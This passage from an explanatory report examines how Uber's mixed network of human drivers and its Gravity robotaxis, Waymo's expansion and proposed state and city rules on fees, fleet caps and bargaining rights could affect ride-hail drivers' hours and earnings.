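Uber's argument has some merit, even though the company is buying at least 35,000 robotaxis. Because Uber can call on drivers at busy times, it needs fewer robotaxis than a driverless-only company would and can add them more slowly, which gives drivers more time to adapt.

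Drivers could still lose most of their hours. Take a district that needs 300 cars for 12 quiet hours of the day, 600 for eight ordinary hours and 1,000 for four busy ones. Without robotaxis, that is 12,400 hours of work for drivers. If Uber adds 300 robotaxis and keeps them running all day, drivers get no work in the quiet hours and 5,200 hours in total. The robotaxis make up less than a third of the cars on the road at the busiest time, but they have taken 58% of the drivers' hours. (Real robotaxis have to stop and charge, so they would take a little less.)

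Drivers would be left with evenings and weekends. Some would like that, because those hours often pay best. Someone who now drives ten hours a day on weekdays would have to find another job.

Uber's decision to buy cars makes it more likely to send a Gravity before a human driver when both are nearby, because an idle Gravity costs its owner money and an idle driver costs Uber nothing. Uber could adopt a rule that protects drivers, but it hasn't published one.

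Uber says its mixed network works because trips are up and earnings have "stayed consistent" in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis have shared its app with drivers. Phoenix is a weak example because so few of the city's Waymos were on Uber's app. In Austin, Gridwise found that hourly pay fell by 5.3% in the year to July 2025, although that period included months before the Waymo service opened. In Atlanta, the drivers' union disputes Uber's claim about the city.

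Popa reported in July that Waymo plans to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, which will allow a better comparison. If drivers' earnings in those cities then fall faster than in similar places, Uber's argument will look much stronger.

### The New Jersey proposal and Uber's interests

Uber has also asked lawmakers to require mixed networks. The best-known example comes from New Jersey documents obtained by Wired's Aarian Marshall. One draft proposal, which is not law, would require human drivers to handle 85% of rides for three years, according to Popa (2026) in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*. HCAMag's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (2026), which relies on the *Financial Times*, attributes the proposal to Uber's lobbyists and reports that it would apply to any robotaxi operator during a pilot period.

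The rule would be much harder for Waymo to meet than for Uber. If Waymo provided 100,000 driverless rides a week in New Jersey, it would also have to provide about 567,000 rides with human drivers. It has no human drivers, so it would have to recruit thousands of them or work through a company like Uber. Uber already has drivers, and robotaxis make up less than 0.5% of its trips. If its mix in New Jersey were the same, Uber could increase the robotaxi share thirtyfold before reaching the limit.

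Critics therefore say that Uber is protecting itself rather than its drivers. A former Uber executive told the *Financial Times*, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Waymo calls such rules unnecessary because its cars already operate in cities where people can also book human drivers, but this doesn't address the worry that those drivers will get fewer trips.

*Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!* (Denning, 2026) describes a July hearing in Washington, DC, where Uber and Waymo argued over drivers' jobs. Uber's representative said that drivers spend their earnings and pay taxes in the city, while robotaxi profits go elsewhere. Waymo's representative conceded that robotaxis would eliminate jobs, but pointed out that companies at the hearing controlled drivers' earnings and kept a significant part of the fares. Both had a point, though Uber's argument also applies to its own Gravity robotaxis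 in San Francisco, whose rides won't produce driver earnings to spend there.

Although Uber's proposal is self-interested, its 15% limit would protect much of drivers' work for three years. It would protect a share of rides but not drivers' pay, and it would expire just as robotaxi fleets were likely to be getting large. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said that pressure from Uber and labour had helped delay robotaxis, but that his union wasn't counting on Uber's support to last. That seems wise, since Uber's interests will change as it buys more robotaxis.

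Most of the money Uber and Waymo spent lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026 wasn't about robotaxis. Of the total reported in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026), $12.7 million came from an Uber-backed group that campaigned to change insurance rules.

### Bargaining rights

Ride-hail drivers are usually independent contractors, who generally have no right to bargain collectively under federal law. States have begun to create that right. California passed a law in 2025 that covers 800,000 gig workers, according to a caption in *Uber announces first market for its specially built autonomous taxis* (Durbin, 2025). In May 2026, Massachusetts drivers became the first in the country to certify a union, the Associated Press reported (Willingham, 2026).

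SEIU 1021 quotes Ashby Resendiz, a San Diego driver, as saying that gig workers have won the right to join a union and will now make sure they have "a real say" in how self-driving cars affect them.

A union could ask Uber for advance notice before Gravitys arrive in a district, or for a dispatch rule that gives drivers a fair share of trips. It has no such influence over Waymo, which doesn't use ride-hail drivers. A pay rise could also hurt drivers by making robotaxis comparatively cheaper. In the earlier cost example, a well-used robotaxi costs 89 cents a mile less than a driver on California's minimum pay, and a 10% raise would widen the gap to $1.18. Uber similarly warns that robotaxi companies may go first to the cities where drivers cost most. The warning is fair, but Uber benefits if it persuades cities to keep drivers' pay low.

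So far, drivers' unions may have achieved more through politics than through bargaining. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, after officials met labour leaders, the state's governor dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services. The App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 people, was among the groups that objected. HCAMag reports that bills stalled in about half a dozen states in 2026, largely because of labour concerns.

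A state that blocks robotaxis preserves drivers' work, but it would also have more injuries than necessary if the Gravity or another robotaxi turned out to be as safe as Waymo's record suggests is possible.

### Fees, fleet limits and retraining

The union for Atlanta's ride-hail drivers asked the city council to add a fee of 50 cents to $1 to each robotaxi ride and spend the money on job training and grants, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The union also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport, where drivers have long found reliable work.

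At 26 trips a day, the fee would raise about $4,700 to $9,500 a year per robotaxi. If each robotaxi replaced four part-time drivers, that would be $1,200 to $2,400 per driver, enough for a short course but not for a year without work. Riders would probably pay most of the fee. It would make robotaxi rides slightly more expensive relative to rides with human drivers, which may be part of the fee's appeal to the union.

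Washington, DC, has the most detailed proposal. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill that Councilmember Charles Allen presented in November. The bill would let ride-hail drivers and contractors who maintain robotaxis or their chargers bargain collectively. It would also limit each operator to 200 robotaxis and the city to 800 in total. Only new legislation could raise those limits.

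The bill also covers the people who help robotaxis from a distance. The city could limit their hours, require them to hold driving licences and decide how many cars each may supervise. A low limit on cars per person would create more jobs and might make the cars safer, but it would make each ride more expensive. If the limit were three, 800 robotaxis would need 267 people on duty at all times.

Popa reported in July that Uber fought an earlier version of the bill, which would have let robotaxis run without a safety driver on board. Uber plans to run the Gravity without one in California, but in Washington it was pushing for a rule that would require mixed networks.

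Operators in Washington would pay 7.5 cents a mile, half the amount in the original bill. If 800 robotaxis each drove 60,000 miles a year, their operators would pay $3.6 million a year. After the city had covered its costs, half the money would go to public transport. For the first three years, a quarter would pay to retrain drivers who had lost work.

That quarter would be at most $900,000 a year, not counting the much smaller permit fees. If the robotaxis replaced 3,200 part-time drivers, that would be about $280 a year per driver. The bill would also provide training for them to work in the robotaxi industry, but under the staffing assumptions above, a fleet of 800 would provide only about 280 full-time jobs.

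Rogers thinks paid robotaxi rides are unlikely to start in Washington before 2028, even if the council passes the bill in 2026. But drivers in the Bay Area may have to compete with the Gravity within four months.
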